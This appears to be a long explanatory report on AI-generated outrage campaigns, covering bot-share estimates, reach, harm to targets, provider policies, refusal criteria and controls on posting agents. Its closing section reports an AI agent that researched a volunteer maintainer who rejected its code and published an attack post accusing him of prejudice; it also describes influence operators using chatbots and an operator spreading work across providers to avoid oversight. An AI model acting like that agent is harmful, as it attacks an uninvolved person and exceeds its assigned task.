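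An organisation that has tested its detector on genuine posts can use the measured false positive rate instead of an assumed one. If the detector flagged 100 of 500 genuine posts from a similar dispute, the rate is 20%, with a likely range of 16.5% to 23.5%. For the first day of the Cracker Barrel backlash, that range would put the true automated share between 37% and 44%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

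The detection rate is harder to measure because the test requires posts known to be automated, and investigators mostly know about the bots that were easy to catch. The measured rate therefore probably overstates how many of a careful operator's posts the detector would catch. If the detector caught 60% of automated posts instead of 80%, with a false positive rate of 20%, the first-day share would be 61% instead of 41%. The detector would miss more of the well-written posts by AI agents, so a low flagged share is weak evidence that a crowd is human.

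Even if 41% of the first-day sample was automated, people still wrote about 31,000 of the 52,000 posts. Gizmodo suggests that companies might ignore outrage like this once they know that part of it is fake, but that would mean ignoring those people too. The 41% figure also counts a post that nobody read the same as one that a million people read.

### Two hundred accounts without an audience

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted in a way that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy, with complaints about electricity prices and cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. Axios reported the story the next day in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). TechRadar's headline, which begins *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*,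 adds that the accounts had posted "to thousands of followers".

None of these numbers measures reach. The number of accounts shows how much effort went into an operation. The number of followers shows how many accounts could have seen a post, but it includes other bots and people who never open the app. Only 200 of the 200,000 accounts in the bot farm had posted about data centres, and X did not say what the rest were doing.

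*X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts X had attributed to bots. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers.

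Posts with no engagement may still have been seen, because most people who see a post don't react to it. When the Riga researchers paid for adverts from fake accounts, about one view in 1,000 led to a like. At that rate, 3,000 views would have a 95% chance of producing at least one like, so 90 posts without any likes probably had fewer than 3,000 views in total. The rate for ordinary posts may differ, but the audience was clearly tiny.

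Linvill found only some of the 200 accounts, and the rest may have used other hashtags. But there is separate evidence that the campaign failed. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described what appears to be part of the same network. Its operators, probably staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about electricity auctions, and posted them with the same hashtag. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

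Both companies need data centres and could benefit if the public saw opposition to the centres as foreign. OpenAI's finding is more believable because it goes against that interest. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March, Axios reported. The 90 unread posts that Linvill found date from January, before the first of those surveys, so the timing also makes it hard to see how they could have caused the rise over the next five months.

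Low reach is common in this kind of operation. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls her earlier work at the Stanford Internet Observatory on six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 tweets. Of these, 84% (592,333) got no likes, but the most successful got 31,303 likes, replies and other responses. An average would hide both facts, so an investigator should report the share of posts with no response and look separately at the few that did best.

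Likes and shares can also overstate reach. DiResta points out that some accounts in a network write posts while others amplify them, so part of the engagement may come from the operation itself. Investigators should exclude engagement from suspected accounts before using the rest to estimate reach. View counts can overstate reach too, because one person can view a post several times and some views may come from bots.

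A better way to measure reach is to start with the audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* examined what appeared in the timelines of 1,496 American survey respondents between April and November 2016. Posts from foreign influence campaigns appeared in the timelines of 70% of them. These posts appeared 786,634 times in all, or about 526 times per respondent. The researchers call this potential exposure, because they couldn't tell whether people scrolled far enough to see each post. But these campaigns evidently got much closer to a real audience than the data-centre accounts did, which suggests that some foreign networks do reach people.

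Few targets of an outrage campaign can get data like that. A company could still ask a few hundred customers whether they have heard the accusation and where. This would count each person once and include those who heard it through television, private messages or conversations with friends, as well as through posts.

### How much the coordinated accounts added

When an accusation has clearly reached many people, a method devised by Di Marco and colleagues can measure how much coordinated accounts contributed. The researchers represent the spread of each tweet as a tree, with the author at the root and each retweeter directly below the person they got the tweet from. The influence of the coordinated accounts is the number of other users directly below them. The researchers then calculate the highest influence that the same number of coordinated accounts could have had anywhere in the tree.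 The score is the actual influence divided by this maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose five people retweet a post directly from its author, and three more retweet it from one of those five. If the person those three retweeted is the only coordinated account, it directly reached three users. A single coordinated account could have directly reached at most five, by being the original author, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

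Suppose a second of the five accounts is also coordinated, but nobody retweeted from it. The influence is still three, but the maximum possible influence for two accounts is seven. They would reach that maximum if one were the root, with four others below it, and the other were the person with three retweeters. The score therefore falls to 3/7, or 0.43. Adding accounts that nobody copies lowers the score even though the campaign reaches just as many people.

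The researchers calculated scores for 4,116 tweets about the 2019 British general election. They excluded tweets whose trees had fewer than 15 accounts or no coordinated accounts, and a few whose trees were too large to process. Most high scores came from small trees with few coordinated accounts. In larger trees, the coordinated accounts typically had about 10% of the maximum possible influence, although a few trees with around 1,000 accounts had fairly high scores.

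This suggests that most coordinated accounts in that election were poorly placed to spread posts, but it doesn't show how many people they reached. If the best arrangement would have reached 2,000 users, a score of 0.1 means the coordinated accounts directly reached 200, whereas a score of 0.6 in the small example means they reached three. The count also leaves out people who read the tweet without retweeting it, people further down the tree, and any effect of early retweets on Twitter's ranking. So coordinated accounts may have given a post its start even if their score is low.

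The trees involve some guesswork. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original author, so the researchers assumed that each user had copied the most recent retweeter they followed. They also relied on a detector to decide which accounts were coordinated. They acknowledge that if the detector labelled many ordinary users as coordinated, real coordination could have looked weaker than it was.

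They got a very different result from state-backed campaigns that the platform had already identified. Because complete trees weren't available, they simulated how a message might spread through each campaign's retweet network. The message started with the campaign's accounts, and each account that received it had a single 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. They ran the simulation 20 times per campaign, then compared the results with those for the same number of other accounts, chosen either at random or from the network's best-connected core.

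Most of the Iranian campaigns, and those from Ecuador and Cuba, did as well as the best-connected accounts or better. Campaigns from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The number of coordinated accounts correlated only weakly with the result (0.14), and that correlation could easily have been chance. Where the accounts sat in the network seems to have mattered more, which fits the simulations of AI agents in which extra accounts helped mainly by getting posts seen.

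These figures describe what the accounts could have done in a model, not how many people Iran or Cuba reached. Di Marco and colleagues also built trees from the same retweet networks, and the campaigns with the highest scores were those that did best in the simulation. The two methods agree, but because both use the same networks, their agreement doesn't confirm that either matches what happened on Twitter.

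The method works only after a post has spread, so it won't help someone decide what to do on the first day of a pile-on. It is more useful for a later review, particularly by a platform, which doesn't have to guess who copied whom.

### Harm to the person attacked

A campaign that hardly anyone else sees can still seriously harm its target, as Schroeder and colleagues warned about swarms. Three hundred abusive messages would add little to a view count, but they might make an employee who received them all close her accounts or stop going to work.

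Wikipedia offers unusually good evidence about how people react to messages with a small audience. Each editor has a public "talk page" where other editors leave comments meant mainly for that editor. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, used software to find toxic comments among all 57 million comments on these pages in six languages. They compared editors who had received a toxic comment with equally active editors who had received an ordinary one.

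On the English Wikipedia, editors were active on about 1.2 fewer days in the 100 days after a toxic comment than the comparison would predict. In the other languages, the loss ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French. Losses were larger after more severe comments. Newcomers seemed especially vulnerable. Those who got a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue contributing than other newcomers.

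A day or so is a small loss, but it followed a single comment, which few other people would have read. The study can't show what several hundred comments would do, and the effect may not grow in proportion to their number. It also can't prove that the comments caused the loss, because a quarrel elsewhere on Wikipedia could have led to both the comment and the editor's withdrawal. But some editors have themselves said that harassment led them to withdraw. In a 2015 survey that Smirnov and colleagues cite, 20% of users who had witnessed harassment had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% had stopped altogether.

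Survey evidence suggests that heavier abuse can lead people who work in public to censor themselves and can harm their mental health. *Tipping point*, a UN Women report (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and writers. Its broad definition of online violence included harassment, threats and the publication of private details. Because of such violence, 41% of the women said they censored themselves on social media and 19% said they did so at work. In connection with the abuse, about 24% had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression, and 13% had been diagnosed with or treated for post-traumatic stress disorder.

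Among the journalists, 45% censored themselves on social media, compared with 30% in a similar survey in 2020. UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* reports that 41% of the women in an earlier report from the same project linked online abuse to offline harm. Down To Earth's *Seven in ten women rights defenders and journalists face online abuse* reports that this harm included stalking and physical assault.

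These percentages can't be generalised to all women journalists, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to answer. The 2020 and 2025 surveys also had different participants, so part of the rise could come from who took part. The questions covered all online violence, without separating organised campaigns from lone abusers or recording how many messages each woman received. The survey is good evidence that online abuse can drive people out of public debate, but it doesn't show how much abuse that takes.

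Counts of public posts can miss the harm a campaign does. An Indian environmental journalist described thousands of WhatsApp messages calling her a traitor. Local activists who had seen the messages confronted her relatives, and she and her colleagues began to withdraw from investigative reporting. Because WhatsApp messages are private, nobody monitoring public posts would have seen the campaign.

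An attack that gets few views may still call for urgent help, so an organisation whose employee is under attack should keep a separate record of what reaches that person. It should note how many messages arrived and from how many accounts, whether any contained threats or private information, and whether any also went to a home address, a relative or an employer. It should also ask the employee how she is coping and whether she has changed what she does or says.

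### Pickup by politicians and the press

Politicians and news organisations can give an accusation a far larger audience than the accounts that started it. Nimmo accounted for this in a scale for influence operations that he developed several years before his work on the data-centre campaign. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes the scale's six categories.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
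|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Investigators can use the scale while a campaign is still running because it relies on public evidence and doesn't require them to know whether anyone changed their mind. It can also help a target decide when to respond. A company might reasonably do nothing about 10,000 posts in one community, but prepare a public answer as soon as a reporter or a senator repeats the accusation.

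By these criteria, the Cracker Barrel backlash reached the highest level. Reporters covered it, Donald Trump Jr. joined in, and the company dropped its new logo. It also deleted web pages about diversity and LGBTQ people, Gizmodo reported. But that rating applies to the whole backlash, and bots were only one part of it. Nobody has shown that Trump Jr. noticed the logo because of automated posts, or that the company would have kept it without them. The activists who complained first already had large followings, and the company also had to worry about its customers and its falling share price.

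The shares rose by as much as 7.4% in premarket trading the day after the company gave in, according to Bloomberg Law. That suggests investors took the backlash seriously. They may have been reacting to the posts, the press coverage, the politicians or the customers, but the share price doesn't show which.

In the data-centre case, X's announcement about the bot farm spread much further than the campaign itself. Stan reported that X's post had 3.2 million views by 1 September. That is about a thousand times as many as the campaign's 90 posts could plausibly have had. News organisations then showed their audiences the campaign's cartoons and complaints, which almost nobody had seen before. An investigator who noted only that mainstream media had covered the accounts could put them in Category Four, even though the coverage was about the accounts being caught.

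Politicians had also begun to blame foreign influence before X announced anything. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* describes a letter from Senator Tom Cotton asking for an investigation, another from Republican leaders of a House committee expressing concern about foreign campaigns, and a claim by the interior secretary that places planning data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes Linvill as saying at about the same time, in June, of Chinese activity on the subject, "We haven't found much." The claim that critics are foreign bots can itself spread through prominent people on thin evidence. DiResta writes that after the announcement, politicians inflated the count of accounts that had posted about data centres from 200 to 200,000.

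That exaggeration harms real critics of data centres more than the bots did, because it gives officials a reason to ignore them. When a platform announces a takedown, it can limit this harm by publishing how many people saw the posts, alongside the number of accounts.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that try to go viral but not for those that don't need a wide audience. The paper gives the example of a commercial service that used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake personas promoting clients' political views. Anthropic, which reported the service in April 2025, said such operations called for measures of how well the personas build relationships and settle into communities. The scale also fits harassment poorly. Abuse that drives a journalist to resign might stay in Category One unless the investigator counts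 her resignation as a concrete action.

It is usually impossible to be certain whether a campaign caused the pickup, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Some evidence can narrow down the answer. If a politician complained before the automated posts surged, the surge can't have prompted the complaint. If a news article quotes or embeds posts from suspicious accounts, or a politician shares one, there is a direct link, although the reporter or politician might have found other examples just as easily. A reporter may also be willing to say how the story came up. In the Cracker Barrel case, an investigator could start by checking whether the first prominent critics had shared posts from the human activists or from the flagged accounts.

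## Writing a model policy on incitement and pile-ons

Detection starts after the posts have gone out. A provider can act earlier, because an organiser who uses a language model has to ask it for the posts, and the model can refuse. To refuse the right requests, the model needs a policy that distinguishes someone posting as many invented people from a customer who is furious about a refund.

Providers write two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, and the provider enforces it by limiting or closing accounts. A second document, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, sets out how the model should behave. A user who asks for 200 abusive replies has broken the usage policy. But if an agent attacks someone no person chose as a target, as seems to have happened to the matplotlib maintainer, no user has asked for anything forbidden. The provider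 then has to rely on the model's rules and on whatever controls surround the agent.

### What providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" but don't define these words. They don't mention pile-ons or how many messages one person may receive. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page of examples, comes closer to covering pile-ons. It prohibits using agents to "coordinate harassment campaigns across multiple platforms or accounts" or to report people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems, which can get a target's account suspended.

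Anthropic has also gathered its rules on online deception in one section. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use its model Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The new section, in force since 12 November, covers hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, and building tools for either. It applies to commercial as well as political deception, so it would cover a firm that posts complaints from fake customers of a rival.

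| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a person | Bans harassment, threats and defamation | Bans harassment campaigns that agents coordinate, and bulk reporting |
| Fake people and fake support | Bans deceit, spam and impersonation | Bans fake accounts, hidden authorship and artificial likes or comments |
| Private information | Bans collecting, profiling or distributing it without permission | Bans using agents to profile people by sensitive traits or personal circumstances |
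| Political campaigning | Bans it, along with lobbying | Permits some of it, with limits on deception |

The two companies differ most on politics. Anthropic once had broad bans on lobbying and campaign content too, but it reconsidered them in its August 2025 *Usage Policy update*. In November 2026 it also dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. So a tenants' group asking for a letter that urges councillors to cap rents could, on a literal reading, break OpenAI's rules but comply with Anthropic's.

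The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI barred content that facilitates harassment, bullying or incitement to violence, and impersonation meant to deceive. It allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm, which might help someone exposing abuse. The 2025 rules for Meta's Llama 4 models forbade inciting or facilitating the harassment of individuals and, separately, fake reviews and other false engagement. Meta had little means of enforcing these rules because anyone could download the models and run them privately. In its much shorter policy of January 2025, xAI mainly asked users to obey the law and avoid harming people. A pile-on can consist entirely of lawful messages, so a policy like that leaves the decision about whether to help mostly to the model.

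### What the models themselves are told

The Model Spec lets users override its user-level rules, but neither users nor developers can override its root-level rules. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), the root-level rules included bans on revealing private information and on tailoring political persuasion to a particular person or group. The rule against "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" was only user-level, so a user could override it by explicitly asking for abuse.

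The exception exists partly because people ask for jokes at their own expense. In one of the Spec's examples, a short, balding professor asks the model to roast him, and the model should do so. But the rule didn't distinguish insults the user wants to hear from those the user wants to send to someone else. The usage policy forbids the second kind, but a model following only this rule might write them.

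In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the values are relevant to pile-ons. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people include the target of a campaign, even though she isn't part of the conversation.

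Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, but the duty to control side effects dropped from root level to user level. Under a new passage, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work. This matters for agents because one agent could otherwise divide an attack among several helpers. Mowshowitz also complains that several rules would give the same answer to many of the new examples, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. A policy on pile-ons could have the same fault if its examples were obvious cases, such as requests to write death threats.

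Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It includes an exercise that is particularly useful here, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the response that would work best across the whole group.

### Requests that are harmless one at a time

A single angry post gives the organiser of a pile-on almost nothing, but a batch of replies in different voices lets one person imitate a crowd. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for one angry post about a restaurant, and 50 of them are taking part in a pile-on. Refusing everyone would block 950 honest complaints to stop 50 posts that those people could write themselves in a few minutes. Now suppose 1,000 people each ask for 200 replies, in different voices, to one named person. Even if 900 of them had innocent reasons, helping the other 100 would produce 20,000 hostile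 messages. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend much on them.

An organiser can avoid the second kind of request by making the first kind 200 times. The 2025 Spec could be read as allowing this, because it told the model to comply with limited requests to paraphrase text the user had supplied. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little from a new version. That is true of one paraphrase, but 200 paraphrases of the same insult can look like they came from 200 people.

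Real operations often consist of small, ordinary requests. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes probable Chinese accounts that asked ChatGPT for short comments and political cartoons criticising American tariffs, and for help editing work reports. An importer or a student could have asked for any of those comments. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users also told ChatGPT to leave out the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and show only President Trump, but a cartoonist might ask for that too.

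A model can refuse to help with a campaign when the organiser explains the plan. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wouldn't help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, a task that can look like office work. The case suggests that refusals mostly stop organisers who are open about their plans, but this is OpenAI's account of its own product, and its reports don't include operations it never noticed.

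In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators, according to the change log of its usage policies. A rule this broad would block a good deal of bulk posting, but it would also block charities and small shops that want help with their posts. A narrower rule can tell the model to count how many messages a conversation has produced for the same target. The model normally can't see other conversations or accounts, so the provider's monitoring has to count messages across them.

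### What incitement law can contribute

Courts have long had to decide when words that stir up a crowd deserve punishment, and two of their tests are useful for drafting a policy.

Experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in 2012, after a series of workshops organised by the UN human rights office. It explains how to apply a treaty that requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It sets a high, six-part threshold for criminal punishment: the context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its extent, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow.

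A model can apply most of this six-part test to a request. Context includes whether a pile-on against the target is already under way. The speaker's standing matters because a post for an account with a million followers can do more damage than the same post for an account with 50. Extent covers both the size of the audience and the number of messages. The test has already proved useful outside criminal law. In 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, applied it to Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook.

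The Rabat plan also distinguishes among criminal speech, speech that might justify a civil penalty, and speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concern. A model can likewise respond in gentler ways than punishment, such as writing part of what the user wants or asking a question first.

The American test is narrower. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A policy can likewise consider what a post is likely to cause soon after it appears, rather than how offensive its words are.

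Neither test would catch most pile-ons. The posts that sent people after the Pittsburgh clinic asked for bad reviews and phone calls, which are usually legal, so the *Brandenburg* test would protect those posts. The Rabat test concerns hatred of national, racial or religious groups, but strangers may attack a teacher over a homework assignment without hating any group the teacher belongs to.

Both tests also apply to one speaker at a time. In a pile-on, each person may write something mild, and the harm comes from the combined messages. Neither test addresses whether the speakers are real. A model should refuse to write unlawful incitement, but if that is all it refuses, it will help with nearly everything an outrage campaign needs.

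### Criteria a model can apply

| Criterion | Favours helping | Favours refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A company, government body or senior official | A private person, or a junior employee |
| Truth | The user describes what she saw, or cites evidence | The user admits it is false, or wants details invented |
| Private information | Office address, complaints line | Home address, personal phone, relatives, children's school |
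| Call to act | Sign, boycott, write to the head office | Contact the person directly, get her sacked, make her afraid |
| Personas | Each message has a real sender | The user wants invented people |
| Volume at one target | One message, or a few drafts to choose from | Dozens of messages for the same recipient |
| Likely harm | Embarrassment, lost sales | Threats, job loss, fear, withdrawal from public life |

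Two of these can justify refusing on their own. A model shouldn't supply a target's private contact details, however badly she has behaved, and it shouldn't invent people to take part in a real dispute. It can offer honest alternatives, for example a public complaints address or a post under the user's own name. The model should weigh the other criteria together. A call to contact a senator is normal, but a call to contact a cashier becomes worrying when 50,000 people will see it.

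The line between a person and an institution can be hard to draw. A café may belong to one woman who put her savings into it, so a model should treat an attack on it more like an attack on her. Someone who became famous yesterday from a ten-second video is still a private person. A manager who refused a refund acted for the company, so a complaint can describe what she did at work, but it doesn't need to include her photograph or surname.

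A model usually can't check whether an accusation is true, and requiring proof would fail most people who were abused without witnesses. The model can still help the user describe what she saw and separate it from what she suspects, and it should add no allegations of its own. The 2025 Spec listed "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the mistakes a model might make. Even when an accusation is true, the response can be excessive, as it would be if a teacher who lost her temper received 200 replies.

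The policy should measure volume by the number of messages each target receives. If a campaigner wants letters to 200 members of parliament, each member receives one, whereas 200 replies to one teacher all reach the same person.

Nobody can predict a post's reach from its text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from February 2026, describes a single batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. A model should therefore judge likely harm mainly by the target's situation.

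### Eight requests

The first and last of these are easy. The ones in between show how the criteria interact.

1. **A passenger wants an angry complaint to an airline that has withheld her refund for three months.** Help. The target is a company and she is the only sender. The new Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret an angry email, and suggests that the model can raise this. One sentence is enough, and then it should write the angry version.

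2. **A tenants' association wants an open letter calling for a boycott of a letting company.** Help. The organisers sign their names, so the coordination is open, and readers can decide for themselves whether to join. The letter can ask people to write to the head office. If it accuses the company of breaking the law, the model should ask what evidence the association has and word the claim to match.

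3. **A union organiser wants 30 different letters to a hospital board about staffing.** Ask who will send them. If 30 nurses will each sign one, the model can help, ideally with a template that leaves room for each nurse's own experience. If the organiser plans to send all 30 under invented names, the model should refuse and offer one letter from the union.

4. **A former employee wants a public post accusing a named manager of sexual harassment.** Help in part. The model should write her account of what happened to her, and she can name him. It should leave out his address and family, and avoid turning a colleague's rumour into a fact. It can mention that he might sue and that an employment lawyer or a journalist could help, but this shouldn't become a reason to keep stalling.

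5. **A man with 80,000 followers wants them to demand the sacking of a shop assistant who was rude to him.** Help in part. He can have a complaint to the shop, or a public post about the service that doesn't identify her. The model should decline to name her or to direct his followers at her, because the punishment would greatly exceed the offence and she has little means of answering him.

6. **A user uploads a viral video of a woman shouting at a bus driver and asks who she is and where she works.** Refuse. She is a private person, and the most likely use of her employer's name is to get her punished. If the user witnessed an assault, the model can help him report it to the police or the bus company.

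7. **A moderator at a school network wants 50 hostile replies to a teacher, in different voices, to test a filter.** Ask what the filter has to catch, then help with an invented teacher and an invented quarrel. The request closely resembles the next one, and refusing it would make schools harder to protect. The moderator could still swap in a real name afterwards, so the replies should refer so often to the invented details that they would make little sense if sent to anyone else.

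8. **A parent wants 200 replies in different voices, aimed at a named teacher who he says humiliated his son.** Refuse. He may well be telling the truth, and he is entitled to complain. But the replies would invent 199 people or more and send all their anger to one woman. The model should offer to write a complaint to the head teacher or the school board, which can hear both sides.

If the last user then asks for a single reply in the voice of "a worried grandmother", the model should connect it with the earlier request. In a new conversation, it might not be able to. Models also follow rules unevenly, even clear ones. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, followed OpenAI's rules less well on political manipulation than on average.

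### The case for looser rules

People with power seldom need a chatbot to defend themselves. A company facing a scandal has lawyers and a communications department, while the cleaner who exposes it may write poorly in her second language. If the model refuses to help her, the company gains an advantage. Exceptions to the rules can also favor the powerful. OpenAI may exempt "specific partners" from some prohibitions case by case, and a government agency is more likely to negotiate such an exemption than a women's shelter or a tenants' group.

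A ban on defamation has a similar bias. A statement is defamatory only if it is false, or in some countries if the speaker can't prove it, and a model can rarely check either. A cautious model will therefore refuse true accusations. Many of the #MeToo posts named people based on one woman's account.

Restrictions on targeting individuals would also have hindered some admired protests. In 1966, black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white-owned shops. Watchers noted the names of people who broke it, and organisers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them. Those named were private individuals, and some suffered violence. A model following the criteria above would refuse to compile that list, but in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the nonviolent parts of the boycott were protected speech.

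If a newspaper rejects an activist's letter, she can send it to another. But one model may serve hundreds of millions of people, so a mistake in its rules affects every similar complaint at once. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument, endorsing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

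### The case for stricter rules

A refusal delays the user by a few minutes, because she can still write her own post. The person the posts target can't opt out, and she may lose her job or stop speaking in public. When the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, the user's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the model did well.

Pile-ons also have no way of setting a fair punishment. A court that fines someone knows the total, but each member of a crowd adds what seems a small and deserved rebuke, and nobody decides when the target has been punished enough. This holds even if every accusation is true and every accuser sincere. Until recently, the effort of writing put some limit on how much abuse one angry person could send. Cheap models have almost removed that limit, but a model's refusal to write abusive messages can restore some of it.

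Defenders of looser rules are right that a model should help with single posts and with accusations that lack proof. Their argument is weaker for fake personas that simulate a crowd. Members of a real movement can each ask for help with their own posts, so a ban on fake personas hinders the movement little. It hinders someone without a movement much more, because he needs the personas to falsely convince others that a crowd agrees with him.

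### Whether the rules can avoid judging the cause

Providers have good reason not to judge which grievances are just. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training a model to obey only socially beneficial instructions would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says the company focuses on how people use its products and doesn't exclude whole industries.

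A drafter can test a rule by reversing the political cause in an example. The model should refuse to write 200 invented replies to a teacher, whether the teacher removed a book from the library or put it there. It should help with a boycott of a company, whether the company ended its diversity programme or started one. If reviewers give different answers to the two versions, either the rule depends on the cause or the reviewers are letting the cause affect their decisions.

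Rules on deception pass this test best. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as those that hide their identity or intentions. The campaign promoted a supposedly Israel-based think tank, with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Anyone may publish such an index, but the operators hid that they were Russian. OpenAI likewise called the argument over American technology policy a "legitimate debate" while banning accounts that tried to manipulate it.

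Even these rules can favour one side, because dissidents in a dictatorship may need false names to stay out of prison. The best answer is probably to allow one pseudonym per person. A model can then help a dissident write under a false name, since it still represents a real person, but refuse to create 50 for her.

Neutrally worded volume rules put groups with less money at a disadvantage. An industry group can pay an agency to write 200 letters, while a village campaign with three volunteers relies on the model. This is a reason for the model to ask about the senders before refusing, as in the hospital case.

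Targeting rules require some judgement. A model has to assess how serious a wrong was to decide whether someone is powerful enough to criticise by name, or whether losing a job would be out of proportion to what she did. A surgeon who hides fatal errors and a shop assistant who was rude are both individuals with employers, but the rules shouldn't treat them alike. The model can at least assess the seriousness of the alleged conduct regardless of whose politics it offends. The Claiborne list is a harder case because the people on it had only shopped at the boycotted stores, and whether naming them was justified depends largely on whether the boycott was.

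All three kinds of rule also let a spontaneous pile-on through. After the dentist killed the lion, thousands of real people could each have asked for one post that broke none of the rules. If a web search shows that a private person is already receiving thousands of messages, the model can still help the user write about trophy hunting and suggest leaving the dentist's name out. But most of the time, the model will have only a reasonable request from one angry person.

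## Setting controls on agents that can post in public

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article accusing a matplotlib maintainer of prejudice. The attack seems to have begun without any request that a model could refuse. Even in a case like this, the operator and the makers of the agent's software can limit what the agent publishes, how often, and about whom.

### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

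MJ Rathbun's operator had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to take part in every code contribution. He had also reserved the task for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explained that he had spent longer describing the task than he would have spent fixing the code so that a newcomer could learn from it, and that an agent would not benefit in that way.

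The agent recorded what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026). It found in Shambaugh's past work that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while he had refused the agent's 36% speed-up. It called this hypocrisy, published a post of about 1,100 words blaming the refusal on prejudice and insecurity, and linked to the post under the rejected code. One of the lessons it listed was "Research is weaponizable". It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

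The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, messaging apps and a schedule. The operator had told it to set itself reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments, and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After people criticised the attack, the operator told it only "you should act more professional". The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

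OpenClaw agents get their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which the software gives the model at every turn. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It had instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no jailbreak, the elaborate prompt usually needed to defeat a model's safeguards and get it to misbehave.

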